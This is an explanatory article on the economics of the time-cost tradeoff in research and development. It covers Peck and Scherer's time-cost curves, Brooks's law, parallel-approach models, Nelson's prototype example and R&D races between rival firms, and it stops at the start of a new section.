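# The time-cost tradeoff in research and the economics of crash programs

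## What it means to buy time in research

The time-cost tradeoff in research and development is the relationship between how soon a team finishes a project and the project's total cost. A sponsor who wants a result earlier can often get it by paying for extra staff, several attempts at the same problem, or equipment that the team orders before it is sure of needing it. The economists Merton J. Peck and F. M. Scherer set out the idea in 1962 in a study of American weapons programs, and Scherer later extended it to competing private firms. The case for hurrying depends on the size of the added cost, since a government or company might pay a tenth more for an earlier result or three times more.

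Crash programs are the extreme case. Their sponsors want to finish as early as possible and treat cost as secondary. The best known are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon. Most research is less hurried, but its managers also have to decide how much more to spend to finish sooner.

### The time-cost curve

In a hypothetical project, an engineering firm needs a coating that lets turbine blades survive a higher temperature, and any coating that passes a fixed test will do. At a normal pace, a small team tries candidate coatings one after another and needs 30 months and $10 million. Finishing in 24 months costs $12 million because the firm has to add engineers, who spend part of their time learning the work and coordinating with one another. Finishing in 18 months costs $16 million because the firm also has to test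 several candidates at once and discard most of them.

| Duration | Total cost | Average spending per month | Cost of each month saved, against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | $10 million | $0.33 million | |
| 24 months | $12 million | $0.50 million | $0.33 million |
| 18 months | $16 million | $0.89 million | $0.67 million |

A time-cost curve joins such points and shows the lowest total cost at which the firm can finish the project in each possible duration. A badly managed project lies above the curve. For example, a team might take 30 months and spend $14 million on the same coating. A better manager could make that work both faster and cheaper, which would bring the project onto the curve. From there, finishing any sooner would cost more.

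The curve in this example is convex, so each further month saved costs more than the one before. Saving the first six months cost the firm $2 million, and saving the next six cost $4 million. If every month saved cost the same, the points would lie on a straight line and the 18-month version would cost $14 million.

To compare projects of different sizes, economists use the time-cost elasticity, the percentage by which total cost rises when a team cuts the duration by 1 percent. Going from 30 to 24 months shortens the coating project by 20 percent and raises its cost by 20 percent, so dividing the percentages gives an elasticity of 1. For changes this large, however, the result depends on the starting point. Going from 24 to 30 months lengthens the project by 25 percent and lowers its cost by 17 percent, which gives 0.67. Using logarithms gives the same elasticity in both directions. With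 C for cost and T for duration, the elasticity between two points is ln(C₂/C₁) ÷ ln(T₁/T₂), which is 0.82 between 30 and 24 months and 1.0 between 24 and 18.

If the elasticity stays at 1 along the whole curve, halving the duration doubles the cost. If it stays at 2, the cost quadruples, and if it stays at 0.5, the cost rises by about 41 percent. Even at 0.5, the curve gets steeper as the duration shrinks, so each month saved costs more than the last.

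At the slow end, the curve can turn upward. If the firm stretches the coating project to 40 months, it keeps paying rent, equipment leases and core staff salaries, and the total cost rises to $11 million. The duration with the lowest total cost, 30 months here, is the minimum efficient time. Between 40 and 30 months the elasticity is negative, about −0.33, which means that going faster also saves money.

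### More money, earlier money and more risk

"Spending more to go faster" can mean raising the total cost, paying the same cost sooner, or accepting a riskier or poorer result. The time-cost curve measures the change in total cost. In the example, the firm spends $2 million more in total and receives the coating six months earlier.

Paying the same total sooner is far cheaper than paying a higher total to finish sooner. For example, a team could do another project in 24 months for $10 million, but a tight annual budget has spread the work over 30. If the sponsor releases the money faster, yearly spending rises from $4 million to $5 million and the total stays the same. The sponsor loses only the return it could have earned on the money in the meantime, about $140,000 if spending is even and the discount rate is 6 percent a year. Annual budgets alone therefore cannot show what speed costs,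 since yearly spending doubles if a program doubles its total cost over the same period or halves its duration at the same total. American defense programs often slow their spending instead. Wood (2013) writes in *Time Is Money* that when current budgets shrink, programs have to give up some performance or spend more slowly and stretch the schedule.

A team can also save time by accepting a worse result or a greater chance of failure. The firm might skip a durability test and deliver its coating in 24 months for the original $10 million. If that lowers the chance that the coating works in service from 90 to 75 percent, the average cost per working coating rises from $11.1 million to $13.3 million, although the project's accounts show no increase. A time-cost curve therefore has to hold the quality of the result and the probability of success constant.

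Wood surveyed 73 program managers taking senior courses at the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the US military's buyers. Faced with a hypothetical budget cut, 48 percent would defer requirements or capabilities and 20 percent would let the schedule slip. In addition, 82 percent reported that their schedules carried moderate to high risk and contained overlap, meaning that a later stage starts before the earlier one is finished. Program managers thus trade time, money and performance against one another, and a record of only time and money leaves out the changes in performance.

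A faster schedule can sometimes improve quality. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, pointed out that a team running many candidate solutions at once may end up with several that work and can keep the best. A team that tries them one at a time saves money by stopping at an early success. If the sponsor values a better-than-adequate result, the extra cost of the fast schedule buys quality as well as time.

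### Where the idea came from

Frederic M. Scherer (1932–2025) was an American economist who studied industry and technological change. He was chief economist of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, from 1974 to 1976, and wrote *Industrial Market Structure and Economic Performance*, which Harvard Kennedy School calls the leading textbook of its field in the 1970s and 1980s. His work on the time-cost tradeoff began earlier, in a three-year Harvard Business School project on the development of advanced weapons. The project's first book, Peck and Scherer's *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), drew on case studies of twelve weapons programs and seven commercial products.

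Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalled how he and Peck expanded a suggestion they first heard at Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, into a diagram plotting development time against cost. They identified three ways to buy time. A sponsor can assign more talent to the work, with diminishing returns. It can overlap tests, starting one before the previous one has yielded all its useful information. Or it can pursue parallel approaches, trying several candidate solutions to one problem at the same time so that at least one succeeds as early as possible. Peck and Scherer also offered a rough rule for trading time against cost, which was that sponsors should develop more valuable weapons faster.

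General Bernard Schriever, who headed the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that there was no tradeoff, because the quickest approach was also the least expensive. Scherer took him to be describing the slow end of the curve, where overheads accumulate and working faster saves money. In the coating example, Schriever would be right about the step from 40 months to 30 and wrong about the step from 30 to 24. The curve includes both cases, so the disagreement is about where real programs lie on it.

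According to The Harvard Crimson (1967), researchers on the Harvard project concluded that the government's incentive policies gave contractors relatively little reason to reduce costs, but that the system provided maximum quality and minimum development time. Programs run on those terms were probably nearer the fast, expensive end of their time-cost curves than Schriever supposed. This is an inference from the incentives, and nobody had measured the curves.

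In his 1965 essay "Government Research and Development Programs", published in a Brookings Institution volume on public investment, Scherer treated the choice of speed as an investment problem in which the sponsor weighs discounted future benefits against development cost. In the 1966 paper he asked whether the tradeoff persists when nobody knows in advance which approach will work, and found that it generally does. In a 1967 paper he added rival firms to the analysis.

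### Why buyers want speed

A research project usually yields little until it is complete, and then it yields a benefit stream, a value per year for as long as the result is useful. If the new coating would save its users $6 million a year, finishing six months sooner is worth roughly $3 million. Scherer stressed that a sponsor who waits loses the benefit during the wait, whereas earlier treatments simply put a fixed price on each month of delay.

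The size of that loss varies greatly among buyers. In war, a weapon that arrives after the fighting ends may be worth almost nothing to the campaign that prompted it. Even in peacetime, a late weapon has less time in service before an adversary's newer equipment makes it obsolete. Governments also pay for prestige, which goes mainly to whoever is first. In industry, the first inventor to file can win the patent and shut out the others. Because a patent's term normally runs from the filing date, each year of development after filing removes a year of protected sales. A company that reaches the market first can charge high prices until competitors arrive and may keep some of its customers afterward.

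Companies that develop AI models can spend more to save time at several stages. They can spread a training computation over more chips, run more experiments in parallel, hire more researchers, or pay suppliers extra to deliver chips and electricity earlier. A model's benefits may last only months before a competitor's newer model draws customers away, and the shorter they last, the larger the share lost with each month of delay. A company that has fallen behind also has to ask whether any amount of money can make up the lost time.

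### Why the curve is hard to observe

A time-cost curve shows what a project would cost at different speeds, but a sponsor carries out the project once and observes only one point on the curve. The firm that spends $12 million and finishes its coating in 24 months never learns what the 18-month version would have cost. Scherer wrote in 1966 that estimating the curve empirically was "exceptionally difficult" because teams can seldom repeat a research project under controlled conditions.

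Comparing fast projects with slow ones can give a badly misleading picture of the time-cost tradeoff. McNutt studied 154 US defense projects in *Reduced DoD product development time*, a 1998 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and found, as Wood reports, that cost rose with the fourth power of development time. A project that took twice as long cost about sixteen times as much. Read as a time-cost curve, this is an elasticity of −4, which would imply that the Pentagon could cut a ten-year program to five years and save more than nine-tenths of the money.

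Few engineers would accept that conclusion, and the most likely explanation is that harder projects both take longer and cost more. A stealth fighter takes longer and costs more than a truck because it contains more unsolved problems. If the turbine firm also ran a much harder project that took 48 months and cost $60 million, a chart of cost against duration for the two projects would slope steeply upward, even though hurrying either one below its minimum efficient time would raise its cost. Wood lists technical complexity first among several reasons why long programs are expensive.

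Some of his other reasons are ways that delay itself raises costs. Longer programs give threats and technologies more time to change, so the military revises its requirements and contractors redo finished work. Each new fiscal year also gives officials another chance to disrupt the funding. Wood cites a 2008 analysis by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, in which costs grew by 72 percent in programs that changed requirements after development began and by 11 percent in those that did not. Difficulty may contribute to this gap too, since ambitious programs have more requirements to change. McNutt's figure therefore combines the effect of delay with the effect of hard problems, and comparing projects cannot separate the two.

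Unplanned delays add a further complication. Williamson, writing on defence acquisition, quotes Peck and Scherer's observation that programs with greater schedule slippage tend to have larger cost overruns, and cites an estimated correlation of 0.57 between the two. This is consistent with a curve on which faster programs cost more, because the curve compares durations that a sponsor could choose in advance, whereas a program that slips has usually run into problems that add both time and cost. In Wood's survey, 40 percent of the managers said that their programs were behind schedule, so a recorded duration often reflects both the sponsor's choice and unplanned delay.

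Urgency can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Sponsors tend to hurry the projects they value most, and they may also give those projects more ambitious goals and larger budgets, so some fast projects will look expensive for reasons other than their speed. Wood found that 58 percent of the managers had an end date set by when the user needed the product, while 18 percent had a date that came from adding up the individual tasks.

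Researchers usually can't compare the same project done at different speeds, so they study the tradeoff in other ways. Planning models compute a whole time-cost curve for one project, but its shape depends on what the planners assume about each task. Researchers also survey engineers about what their projects would have cost at other speeds, which relies on expert judgment. Records of many projects contain real costs, but analysts must correct them for difficulty. Histories of crash programs show what an extreme pace cost and what the money bought, with no slower version for comparison. Experiments on AI training come closest to direct measurement because engineers can repeat the same computation at several speeds, although they leave out most of the research around it. The prices that AI companies pay for earlier delivery show how much speed is worth to a buyer, which can be well above what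 it costs the supplier to provide.

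## Why faster research costs more: the theory

Peck and Scherer describe how a sponsor can shorten a project by adding staff, overlapping stages of work or trying several approaches in parallel. Each method tends to cost more per month saved the more the sponsor relies on it. A sponsor large enough to affect the market for scientists also pays higher salaries when it hires quickly. These are the usual reasons to expect a convex time-cost curve, but each depends on conditions that a particular project may not meet.

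### Adding people to a project

The best-known account of why each added worker helps less comes from software. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system for IBM, objected in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to measuring jobs in person-months, because the unit implies that people and months are interchangeable. They are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and never need to talk to one another, as in reaping wheat. Some tasks cannot be divided, so extra workers save no time. Most research and engineering falls between these extremes.

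Brooks separated the burden of a larger team into training and communication. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so training grows in proportion to the number of people. Communication grows faster. If each person's work has to fit with everyone else's, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who need to coordinate. Doubling the team from ten to twenty more than quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190.

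A hypothetical job of 60 person-months shows how this produces a convex curve. If each pair of team members loses 5 percent of one person's working time to coordination, a team of n people does n − 0.05 × n(n−1)/2 person-months of useful work each month.

| Team size | Useful work per month | Months to finish | Person-months paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.85 | 21.1 | 63 |
| 10 | 7.75 | 7.7 | 77 |
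| 20 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 114 |
| 30 | 8.25 | 7.3 | 218 |

Going from 3 people to 10 saves about 13 months and adds roughly one person-month of work for each month saved. Going from 10 to 20 saves two more months and adds 18 person-months for each. With 30 people, the job takes longer than with 20 and requires almost twice as many person-months. Managers can reduce this effect by splitting staff into groups that coordinate only through their leaders, which removes most of the links between people. Brooks's count of links is an upper limit for teams in which people coordinate in pairs, and a well-organized project can grow much larger before extra people slow it down.

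Hiring partway through a project is worse. In an example from Brooks, three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, but the first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the experienced staff spends the third month training them, and the team loses some finished work when it divides the job again among five people. The project finishes after about five months, as it would have with the original three, but it uses 21 person-months instead of 15.

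Brooks condensed this into what is now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He said he was "oversimplifying outrageously", and he supported the law with experience and worked examples rather than measurements. The law also concerns late projects. A project that starts with five people still has to train and coordinate them, but it doesn't have to redivide half-finished work or take an experienced engineer off it at a critical moment. A sponsor who decides to hurry at the outset should therefore pay less to save the same amount of time than one who decides halfway through.

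### Scarce skills and rising pay

A faster project uses more person-months because of diminishing returns, and if the necessary skills are scarce, each person-month also costs more. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most American research spending goes to salaries and that the supply of researchers is inelastic, meaning that higher pay attracts few additional ones in the short run. When the government spends more on research, it therefore raises pay as well as buying more work.

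Goolsbee used wage data from a large US household survey and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defense. The column *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* points out that in Goolsbee's results, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense, got no such increases. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore a less likely explanation. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, spending that seems to buy 100 units of additional research buys between 67 and 77.

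This effect is stronger for a sponsor in a hurry, which usually has to raise pay for its existing staff as well. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 physicists at $150,000 each, needs 150 at once, and can attract the extra 50 only by paying everyone 10 percent more. Its annual wage bill rises from $15 million to $24.75 million, so each additional physicist costs $195,000, or 30 percent more than the original salary. If the laboratory could wait for universities to train more physicists, it might avoid most of that 30 percent premium.

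Goolsbee measured the effect of federal spending as a whole. A single small project can usually hire a few people at the going rate, but the effect on pay matters when a program is large compared with the supply of some skill, or when many companies hurry to hire the same people. Employers who receive no government money then have to pay more too. Goolsbee argued that federal funding crowds out private research for this reason, so part of what a public crash program gains comes from work that other laboratories no longer do. The price of scarce equipment should rise in much the same way if its makers can't expand their factories quickly.

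### Starting before the information is in

When stages overlap, engineers commit money before they have all the results of the previous stage. If the turbine firm orders its coating equipment three months before durability tests finish, it might commit $1 million with a 20 percent chance that the results make the equipment useless, for an expected waste of $0.2 million. If it orders six months early, it might commit $2 million with a 40 percent chance of waste, for an expected waste of $0.8 million. Doubling the overlap quadruples the expected waste in this example because the firm puts more money at risk and knows less when it does so.

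The cost of overlap therefore depends on how much engineers still have to learn at each stage. Burton Klein, an economist at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, investigated this using about fifty case studies. His *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) reports that four of six fighter aircraft ended up with different engines from those originally planned, and five of the six needed extensive changes to their airframes. Klein also looked at 35 estimates of completion dates from eight missile programs. The errors in those estimates shrank at a roughly constant rate as development went on, so a manager who committed to production halfway through still faced much of the original uncertainty.

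The fighter that sponsors had pressed hardest and given the most initial funding underwent the most extensive modifications before entering service. Klein thought that developers gained a good deal by rushing equipment into tests, but that rushing it into production was entirely different. Early production commits money before engineers have the information that tests provide.

In a comment on Klein's paper, Scherer replied that some uncertainties fall faster than others. Engineers usually find out early whether a design is feasible and roughly how well it will perform, but they learn about reliability, operating cost and military usefulness late. Overlap should therefore be cheap when the next stage depends mainly on feasibility, and expensive when it depends on reliability.

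Scherer and Klein also disagreed about how much of the redesign was avoidable. Scherer guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical difficulties caused less than 30 percent of the departures from planned time and cost. He blamed the rest on causes such as optimistic bids, funding problems and deliberate changes of plan. One fighter went through four engines partly because a higher-priority aircraft had taken the first choice. Klein wanted far more evidence before accepting this, and pointed out that the right decision usually looks obvious afterward. If Scherer was right, a sponsor can make overlap much cheaper by fixing the design early and refusing changes. Both relied on case studies from their own research groups, and neither could show what the same aircraft would have cost on a slower schedule.

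### Scherer's model of parallel approaches

Planning studies of the early 1960s also produced convex curves, but most of them assumed that adding workers to a task yields diminishing returns. In 1966 Scherer thought that uncertainty might be a more important cause, and he built a model without diminishing returns to see whether the tradeoff would still appear. He had in mind problems where researchers can list many candidate solutions but each is unlikely to work. In the search for the antibiotic aureomycin, for example, researchers tested several thousand microorganisms.

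In the model, a sponsor has N approaches available. Each costs M, takes one period to carry out and succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability q = 1 − p. One approach's result has no effect on another's chances, and a single success solves the problem, so further successes add nothing. The probability that at least one of the N approaches works is

P = 1 − q^N

With ten approaches and p = 0.2, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.89. The schedule doesn't change this chance as long as the sponsor is willing to try all ten. It affects only how long the sponsor waits and how many approaches the sponsor pays for.

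Suppose it spreads the approaches evenly over T periods, in batches of N/T, and stops as soon as one works. Expected cost, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is then

E(C) = (NM/T) × [1 + q^(N/T) + q^(2N/T) + … + q^((T−1)N/T)]

The term outside the brackets is the cost of one batch. The sponsor always pays for the first batch, so the sum starts with 1. The sponsor pays for the second only if every approach in the first fails, which has probability q^(N/T), and for the third only if every approach in the first two fails. The sum in brackets is also the expected number of periods until the sponsor succeeds or runs out of approaches, so expected cost is the cost of a batch multiplied by this number.

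For the ten approaches, the formula gives these results.

| Schedule | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost of each period saved, against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.5M | 4.46 periods | |
| Five batches of two | 5.0M | 2.48 periods | 0.25M |
| Two batches of five | 6.6M | 1.33 periods | 1.5M |
| All ten at once | 10M | 1 period | 10.3M |

Running the approaches in pairs instead of one at a time nearly halves the expected wait and raises the expected cost by only 11 percent. Moving from the second-fastest schedule to the fastest saves a third of a period and raises the expected cost by half. The time-cost elasticity rises from about 0.2 between the two slowest schedules to 1.4 between the two fastest. The curve is convex even though every approach costs the same and extra workers are no less productive than earlier ones. The sponsor pays more because it buys approaches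 that an earlier success would have made unnecessary.

The model also has a minimum time to a result. Each approach takes a full period, so adding more approaches cannot produce a result sooner than that. To go faster, the sponsor has to shorten the individual approaches by adding people or overlapping their stages, which adds to the cost.

Equal batches cost slightly more than necessary if the sponsor only wants a given chance of success by a deadline. Running four approaches and then six costs 6.46M on average, compared with 6.64M for two batches of five, because an early success cancels a larger second batch. The expected wait rises from 1.33 periods to 1.41. For 60 approaches with a 5 percent chance of success each, Scherer calculated that the cheapest six-period schedule has batches of 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. It costs only 3.3 percent less than equal batches, so the costs in the table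 are close to the true minimum.

### How the price of hurrying grows with confidence

Scherer compared running every approach in one period with spreading the same approaches over 25. For a 99 percent chance of success, the one-period schedule cost about 4.3 times as much. The ratio fell to 3.0 at 95 percent, 2.0 at 80 percent, and 1.4 at 50 percent. These ratios hardly changed when he varied the individual approaches' odds of success from 1 to 50 percent.

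Running all N approaches at once costs NM, while running them one at a time until one succeeds costs M × P/p on average, because each trial has probability p of success. The ratio of the two costs is Np/P, or 2.24 for the ten approaches above. When p is small, reaching an overall probability P takes about −ln(1−P)/p approaches, so the ratio becomes −ln(1−P)/P, which doesn't depend on p. It equals 4.65 when P is 99 percent and 1.39 when P is 50 percent, close to Scherer's figures for 25 periods.

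A sponsor who wants to be nearly certain of success needs a long list of approaches. A patient sponsor tries them one at a time and rarely reaches the end of the list, while a hurried one tries them all at once and pays for every one. A sponsor who accepts even odds of success needs only a short list and will often have to try most of it anyway, so hurrying adds less to the cost. Sponsors of crash programs usually want near certainty as well as speed, so hurrying adds the most to their costs.

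### Relaxing the assumptions

In practice, approaches differ in their chances of success, and a patient sponsor can start with the best. Suppose one of the ten approaches has a 60 percent chance and the other nine about 14 percent each, which leaves the overall chance at 0.89. Trying them one at a time, best first, now costs 3.2M on average instead of 4.5M and takes 3.2 periods instead of 4.5. Running all ten at once still costs 10M. Faster research still costs more, but running all ten at once now saves less time and carries a larger premium. Scherer reached the same conclusion for approaches that differ in cost, because postponing any expense that might prove unnecessary lowers the expected total.

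The model assumes a constant cost per approach, which is doubtful when many approaches run in parallel. In his comment on Klein, Scherer described two problems that don't show up in the spending on each approach. Running many approaches spreads the most talented engineers thinly, and it can generate alternatives faster than managers can evaluate them. He had seen projects where decision making broke down for this reason and caused costly delays. Both effects make the fast end of the curve steeper than the table shows.

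Learning also makes the slower schedules cheaper and shorter. Researchers can sometimes learn from a failed approach which of the others are more promising, but they can use that knowledge only on approaches they haven't started. A sponsor who runs all ten at once learns nothing in time to use it, so the cost and length of the one-period schedule don't change.

A faster schedule may also reduce some costs. Teams working at the same time may exchange ideas, a larger effort may justify specialized equipment, and rivalry may make people work harder. Scherer allowed that if these effects are strong, cost could fall as the sponsor moves from a very slow schedule to a somewhat faster one, so the time-cost curve would bend back upward at its slow end. He called this an empirical question with little evidence, but he gave reasons for doubting that the effect is large. Researchers probably learn more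 from finished work than from parallel work, and they can often hire consultants or rent equipment without running more approaches. He also thought the incentive from rivalry peaks with only a few competing projects. Teams within one organization tend to follow the ideas its leaders favor, so ten parallel approaches may provide fewer than ten independent chances of success. His example was the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks to protect missiles re-entering the atmosphere.

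Scherer had no measurements to weigh against these arguments, and later data suggest that the slow end of the time-cost curve matters more than he expected. In *Time Compression (Dis)Economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida estimated that about 88 percent of 459 oil and gas investments would have cost less if the companies had finished them sooner. These were capital projects rather than searches among uncertain approaches, so they provide little evidence about the parallel-approach model.

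The size of the penalty depends most on the assumption that a second success is worthless, because a patient sponsor has less reason to stop early if another success might be better. A sponsor who intends to see all ten results pays 10M on any schedule, so running them together costs nothing extra. Even a sponsor who sees every result may have few successes to choose from. With 50 approaches that each have a 5 percent chance, the probability of at least one success is 0.92, but the probability of five or more is about 0.10.

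Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, simulated research of this kind as throwing darts at a board with 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. Across 40 boards, the average payoff was about $7,000, while the largest payoff on each board averaged about $335,000. At $6,000 a throw, a thrower with perfect aim would stop after 22 throws, having hit every payoff worth more than its cost. Throwers who hit cells at random did best with 50 throws, though that number depended partly on luck in the simulation. They made about $150,000 after costs, even though some darts landed on cells they had already hit. When a few results are worth far more than the rest, many of the approaches that look redundant in the 1966 model are worth paying for. The simulation gives a reason to run many trials, but it doesn't show what it costs to run them sooner because it included no slower schedule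 for comparison.

### Nelson's fighter

In 1961 Richard Nelson, another RAND economist, published a well-known example in which parallel work is both faster and cheaper. An air force wants a new fighter and can't tell from drawings which design will be easy to finish. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. After testing it, engineers know whether the design is good (a 40 percent chance) or poor (60 percent). A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months.

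With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes at once, the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. The second prototype raises the chance of having a good design from 40 to 64 percent. Since a good design saves $50 million, the extra 24 percentage points are worth $12 million, more than the $10 million the prototype costs. A third prototype adds 14.4 percentage points, worth only $7.2 million, so from the third prototype on, going faster raises the expected cost.

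The result depends on the price of a prototype. If each one cost $15 million, a second would add more to the total cost than it saved, and working in parallel would be faster but more expensive. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier RAND memorandum, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects most clearly when the sponsor wants large technical advances, is unsure which alternative is best, and can build prototypes cheaply relative to the whole system. Klein's cases suggest that the last condition is often met. He reported that building a preliminary jet engine for $5 million to $15 million could greatly improve predictions of the final engine's performance, while full development could cost more than $150 million. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) described the parallel strategy as continuing two or more approaches until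 managers can make a clear choice.

Scherer objected that Nelson had compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype that the air force must finish even if it proved poor. The air force could also abandon a poor design after testing it and build another. The table adds this option to Nelson's figures. In the "in turn" rows, the air force stops at the first good design, or finishes the last prototype even if it is poor.

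| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four prototypes in turn | $78.2 million | 67.4 months |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |
| Up to two in turn | $84.0 million | 62.8 months |
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

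The cheapest strategy is now also the slowest, so the air force again has to pay for speed. The single prototype lies above the time-cost curve because two at once cost less and finish sooner. The remaining strategies do not form a convex curve, because each month saved costs about $1.25 million when moving from four prototypes in turn to three, but only about $0.33 million when moving from two in turn to two at once. Thomas Marschak, also at RAND, showed in 1967 that parallel strategies can produce a convex curve, but that there are important exceptions.

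Part of the irregularity comes from requiring the air force to accept the last design however it tests. If it can keep building prototypes one at a time until it finds a good design, the expected cost is $75 million and the expected time is 70 months. Building two at a time until one is good costs $81.3 million and takes 51.3 months. Building three at a time costs $88.3 million and takes 45.5 months, and four at a time costs $96.0 million and takes 43.0 months. Each month saved costs $0.33 million when moving from one prototype at a time to two, $1.2 million from two to three, and $3.0 million from three to four, so the curve is convex, as in Scherer's model. Repeated pairs also cost $6.75 million less than Nelson's two parallel prototypes and take only about two weeks longer.

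## How much speed is worth paying for, alone and against a rival

A time-cost curve shows what it costs to save another month. To choose a schedule, a sponsor also has to know what that month is worth. In the 1966 paper that modeled parallel approaches, Scherer's rule was that a sponsor should shorten the schedule until saving one more period would cost as much as the sponsor gains by having the result one period earlier.

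### The best duration for a sponsor without rivals

Scherer's rule, as an equation, is

−C′(T) = P × b × e^(−rT)

The left side is the rate at which cost rises as the sponsor cuts the duration T. On the right, b is the benefit per year at completion, P is the probability that the project succeeds, and the last term converts the benefit to present value at the discount rate r. Because the cost curve is convex, a sponsor who keeps shortening the schedule eventually pays more to save a month than the month is worth.

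Suppose a project is certain to succeed and costs 400/T million dollars, where T is its duration in years. It yields $100 million a year from completion until ten years after the start, when something better replaces it. Ignoring interest, shortening the project slightly costs 400/T² million dollars per year saved. This equals the $100 million gained per year saved when T is two, so two years is the most profitable duration.

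| Duration | Development cost | Cost of saving time, per year saved | Benefits lost while waiting | Cost plus lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $100 million | $25 million | $400 million | $500 million |
| 3 years | $133 million | $44 million | $300 million | $433 million |
| 2 years | $200 million | $100 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| 1.5 years | $267 million | $178 million | $150 million | $417 million |
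| 1 year | $400 million | $400 million | $100 million | $500 million |

Here, a schedule six months too short or too long costs less than $20 million more than the best one, so a sponsor with only a rough idea of the curve can still do well. A more valuable result justifies a faster schedule. If the benefit were $400 million a year, the best duration would fall to one year and the development cost would double to $400 million.

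Scherer assumed that benefits end on a fixed date, so each year of delay loses a full year of them. But if the project produces a machine that wears out after ten years of use, delay postpones the benefits without reducing them, and the sponsor loses only interest. With a 6 percent discount rate, the best project duration would then be a little over three years.

### Larger benefits justify more approaches at once

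The rule also determines how many approaches a sponsor should run in parallel. In the earlier example of ten approaches costing M each, a sponsor that gains 1M from each period saved should run them in pairs. At 5M a period, it should run two batches of five, and at 20M all ten at once.

The sponsor also has to decide how many approaches to authorize. The tenth approach matters only if the first nine fail, which happens 13 percent of the time, and it then has a one-in-five chance of working. It therefore raises the overall chance of success by 2.7 percentage points, and is worth authorizing only if success is worth more than about 37 times the cost of one approach.

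The total number of approaches and the planned duration affect each other. Finishing sooner leaves more years of benefits, which justifies trying more approaches. More approaches make success likelier, which makes speed more valuable. Scherer couldn't solve this problem algebraically, so he computed the net value of many combinations of approaches and duration. He used eight benefit levels and gave each approach a chance of success between 1 and 20 percent.

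The best total number of approaches and the best number per period both rose with the benefit per period, but the best planned duration followed no consistent pattern. The number of approaches per period mattered most. If five per period is best, a plan for 20 approaches over four periods is worth nearly as much as one for 30 over six.

This happens because the sponsor will probably never reach the later periods of a long plan, and interest reduces their value further. Scherer concluded that managers should concentrate on choosing the right number of approaches for the coming year, then plan again using what they have learned.

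### Racing a rival

Competition changes how much a firm gains by finishing a year sooner, but not how much everyone else gains. Suppose a rival is working on the same $100 million-a-year product, and whoever finishes first takes the whole market. The firm is sure to win if it finishes within one year. If it takes two, there is a 37.5 percent chance that the rival has already won, and the firm's expected benefits fall from $900 million to $500 million. Finishing a year sooner is therefore worth $400 million to the firm.

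By Scherer's rule, the firm now finishes in one year and spends $400 million, which is $200 million more than the two-year schedule costs. Finishing a year earlier is worth only $100 million to society. The other $300 million that the lead is worth to the firm comes from not losing the market to the rival, and buyers would have had the product either way.

Scherer (1967), in *Research and Development Resource Allocation Under Rivalry*, analyzed a firm with no rivals, then two competing firms, and finally any number. He examined Cournot reactions, in which each firm treats its rival's plan as fixed and chooses its own best reply. If the firm in the example knows when its rival will finish, its best replies are these.

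| Rival's expected date | Firm's best reply | Development cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later than 2 years | Finish in 2 years | $200 million | $600 million |
| 1 year | Finish just before 1 year | $400 million | $500 million |
| 6 months | Finish just before 6 months | $800 million | $150 million |
| 4 months | Drop out | $0 | $0 |

A rival that is far from finishing does not change the firm's pace. If the rival is closer, the firm speeds up as long as the market is worth more than the cost of finishing first. When the rival is less than about five months from finishing, the market is not worth that cost, and the firm lets the rival win.

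A firm gives up the race sooner if second place is worth something. Suppose the follower can still earn $25 million a year, and the leader's income falls by that amount once the follower arrives. The follower's best schedule is then four years, for a net gain of $50 million. Racing earns more than following only if the rival will take longer than about six and a half months to finish. A firm that gives up the race in this case extends its schedule from two years to four and stays in the market.

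Firms rarely know when a rival will finish. Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, modeled a firm that has to plan its spending without knowing how much work success will take or what its rivals are doing. Such a firm has to act on its estimate of the risk that a rival finishes first, and if it overestimates that risk, it will pay for more speed than it needed to win.

Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, argued that competition can bring innovations too early. If two identical firms in the example each try to finish just ahead of the other, neither has a reason to stop until development time falls to five months. Development then costs about $958 million, which is everything the winner will earn. Society receives the product 19 months earlier than the best date, and the race uses up the entire $600 million that a two-year project would have gained.

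That outcome is an extreme case because it requires equally capable firms and a winner who takes everything. If one firm could do the same work at half the cost, it would only need to finish just before the date at which its rival drops out. It would spend about $479 million and keep about the same amount.

### When private speed is too slow

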